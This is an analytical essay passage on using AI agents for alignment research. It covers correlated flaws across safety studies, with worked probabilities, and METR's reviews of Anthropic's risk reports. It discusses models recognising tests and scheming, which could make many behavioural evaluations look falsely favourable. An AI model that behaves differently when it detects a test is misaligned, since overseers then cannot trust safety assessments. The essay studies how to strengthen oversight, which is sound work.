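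Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that tests a model for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test may see the name and realise what the test is for. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not look for it.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* reports surprising tricks, and some AI-written papers have reported numbers from the wrong experiment. Both examples support this premise, but people found and understood all of these errors. A reviewer may miss an unfamiliar mistake once, after which it may become easy to check for.

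The problem would be more serious if people couldn't follow the research at all. Bowkis and colleagues expect that solutions for very capable systems might rely on concepts people don't have. So far, the agents' methods in the weak-to-strong project have been understandable, though the researchers describe some as alien. They expect that if developers reward only results, agents will eventually produce methods that are hard to verify, and they suggest also training agents to make their work easy to follow.

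#### Many studies can share one flaw

Ten favourable studies provide much less reassurance if they all depend on the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues give an example in which ten papers each suggest that a model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of why models behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong.

Suppose a team starts with even odds that a model is safe. Each study gives a favourable result 90% of the time if the model is safe and 45% of the time if it isn't, so each favourable result doubles the odds that the model is safe. After ten independent favourable results, the odds are 1,024 to 1, which leaves about a 0.1% chance that the model is unsafe.

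Now add a 10% chance that the studies share a flaw that makes all ten favourable whatever the model is like. The chance of seeing ten favourable results becomes:

- 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.414 if the model is safe
- 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.45¹⁰ = 0.100 if the model is unsafe

The chance that the model is unsafe is now 0.100/(0.100 + 0.414), or about 20%. Adding more studies with the same possible flaw can make matters worse:

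| Chance of a shared flaw | Chance the model is unsafe after 10 favourable studies | Chance the model is unsafe after 20 favourable studies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 2.8% | 7.1% |
| 10% | 19.5% | 32.3% |
| 25% | 32.9% | 42.3% |

A safe model would get favourable results in all of 20 sound studies only 12% of the time, so a perfect record starts to suggest that something is wrong with the studies. One favourable study that can't have the flaw would help far more than ten that might. It would reduce the 19.5% to about 11%.

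The 10% is an assumption. Nobody knows the right figure for real safety research, but there are specific reasons to think it isn't zero. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If they do, many behavioural tests could give overly favourable results at once.

Agents may add to the problem because they tend to have the same ideas. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents no particular direction, most soon concentrated on a few methods. Giving each agent a different starting direction prevented this and produced better scores. But all nine were copies of the same model, and different methods can still depend on the same mistaken assumption.

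A team can look for a shared flaw by running all ten studies on a model it deliberately trained to misbehave. If the results are still favourable, something is wrong with the studies, but unfavourable results don't rule out a flaw that appears only with naturally occurring faults. Wen and colleagues (2024) tried a technique that had almost perfectly detected a fault another team had deliberately trained into a model, and it did no better than chance at detecting wrong answers from their own models.

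#### A wrong approval may come too late to correct

Science can recover from bad judgement because researchers test, reject and revise one another's ideas. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't depend on this, because a mistaken safety assessment may not be tested until a dangerous model is released. In the programme they describe, each generation of agents also helps assess the next, so a wrongly approved model would help assess its successor.

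Developers have so far been able to release models, observe problems and correct them. A review by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows how assessors depend on this ability. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no".

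METR agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. Waiting until after release for such evidence is reasonable if a developer can withdraw a faulty model in time, but it would be a poor plan for a model that could cause irreversible harm.

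### Why agents might still be useful

Jan Leike, Joe Carlsmith and Joshua Clymer had all published proposals for using AI in alignment research before Bowkis and colleagues wrote their paper. All three responded to the same worries that the paper discusses, and Leike and Clymer also commented on it.

Leike's 2022 proposal relies on judging work being easier than producing it. For example, someone who could not have found a proof may still be able to follow it. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Leike co-wrote, reports that understanding and checking the agents' methods took far less time than devising them would have. This supports his argument when methods are clearly explained and have a numerical score. But quick checking isn't always accurate, as the experiments with planted errors showed, and people may be as bad at judging an overall safety assessment as they are at producing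 one.

Carlsmith emphasises in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that much alignment research is experimental and comparatively easy to check. Agents could run thousands of experiments, leaving researchers more time for the difficult judgements. The weak-to-strong project suggests this is already practical. It also shows that checkable work still requires judgements, such as whether a score measures the right thing and whether a result with small models matters for large ones. An expert can approve the code and the score without settling either question.

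In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), Clymer describes how developers could hand over responsibility to AI agents once they have good reason to trust them. If developers do this in stages, people can compare the agents' work with their own while they can still check it, and no model is much more capable than the last. Early mistakes are then more likely to be recoverable.

However, each stage adds another approval that could be wrong. If each approval has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in ten stages is about 40%. Staging works best if developers use each new generation to recheck earlier approvals and stop when they find a mistake. Staging becomes less reliable if agents' work gets harder to judge with each stage, because a good record on easy tasks is weak evidence about hard ones.

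The three arguments support giving agents a large share of the experimental work now. They provide much less support for letting agents write the overall safety assessment, or for letting people approve one they cannot reliably judge.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An outside reviewer can reduce the risk that researchers approve their own assumptions. METR's reviews of Anthropic in late 2026 are useful examples because METR published the terms it worked under.

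| METR's work | What METR used | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September: research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Mainly information from Anthropic, plus a few tests over ten working days | Could review and edit METR's draft summary before METR signed off on it |
| October: misalignment section of the August risk report | Only the internal version of the report | Could veto publication or redact any part, but did neither |
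| November: speed of research at Anthropic, and the related section of the August report | Extensive internal data and interviews over 11 weeks | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The September summary includes an explicit sign-off. METR (2026) had scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member, and called its assessment preliminary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight". They made minor changes after comments from Anthropic but kept their conclusions.

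*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that for the November work, METR studied data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

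Anthropic's public August report described the effect of AI on its research as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, giving a central estimate just below two and calling a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. Without access to internal documents, readers of the public version couldn't have known how close the estimate was to the limit.

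In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), went further and thought from reading her colleagues' assessment that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A summary that mentioned only METR's agreement about the risk would omit its view that the models may have crossed the early-warning threshold.

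METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also shows how the redactions affected METR's work, with a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain about it. Outsiders therefore have to take some of METR's reasoning on trust, but the table shows them which parts.

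Like the certificate for the incident table, these statements list the reviewer, scope, evidence and exclusions. A reader can't learn from them how often METR's reviewers would notice a serious flaw in a safety argument. With Anthropic's cooperation, someone could measure this by altering a few claims in a draft risk report and counting how many the reviewers questioned.

### What scalable oversight would have to add

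Critique, debate and decomposition can all help an expert judge a single study, but an overall safety assessment poses two further problems.

Splitting the assessment into smaller questions still leaves some hard judgements, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next commercial model. If experts give too much weight to one experiment, every assessment that relies on it could be wrong.

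The answers also have to be combined correctly. In a typical debate, the models break a claim into logical steps, so the conclusion follows if every step is right. But a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another. An expert could correctly judge each of the ten studies in the earlier example and still arrive at 0.1% instead of 20%. The oversight method would need to identify what could make all ten wrong together and estimate how likely that is.

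Engineers who build safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) have proposed drawing such dependencies as a network. A network would help with known connections, such as two papers that use the same technique, but it can't include a shared flaw that nobody has thought of. The team could allow for one by assuming a minimum probability that such a flaw exists, although that number would be hard to choose.

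Training agents on easier tasks might improve their judgement on harder ones. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope of getting better at designing experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. But if the existing tests measure honesty poorly, the agent could become very good at predicting misleading results. Researchers can't tell whether the skill has carried over unless they can judge the new experiments.

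Bowkis and colleagues suggest developing oversight methods on tasks with known answers. Researchers could use questions that specialists can judge but non-specialists can't, and see whether a method brings the non-specialists' answers closer to the specialists'. Agents could also try to continue research projects whose results appeared too late to be in their training data. To test how well agents combine dependent evidence, researchers could ask them to predict groups of related events.

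Another proposal would test the whole review process. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team would try to find them with AI help. The results would show which kinds of error survive each kind of review, just as planting errors in a table shows which kinds survive a review of the table.

If agents replaced a large body of research with a few new studies, experts might also have less to combine and could examine each study closely. Bowkis and colleagues would score these studies by how well a separate agent could use them to predict the conclusions of the original papers. But if all the original papers shared a mistake, the new studies could score well by reproducing it, so at least one expert would still need to look for evidence outside the collection.
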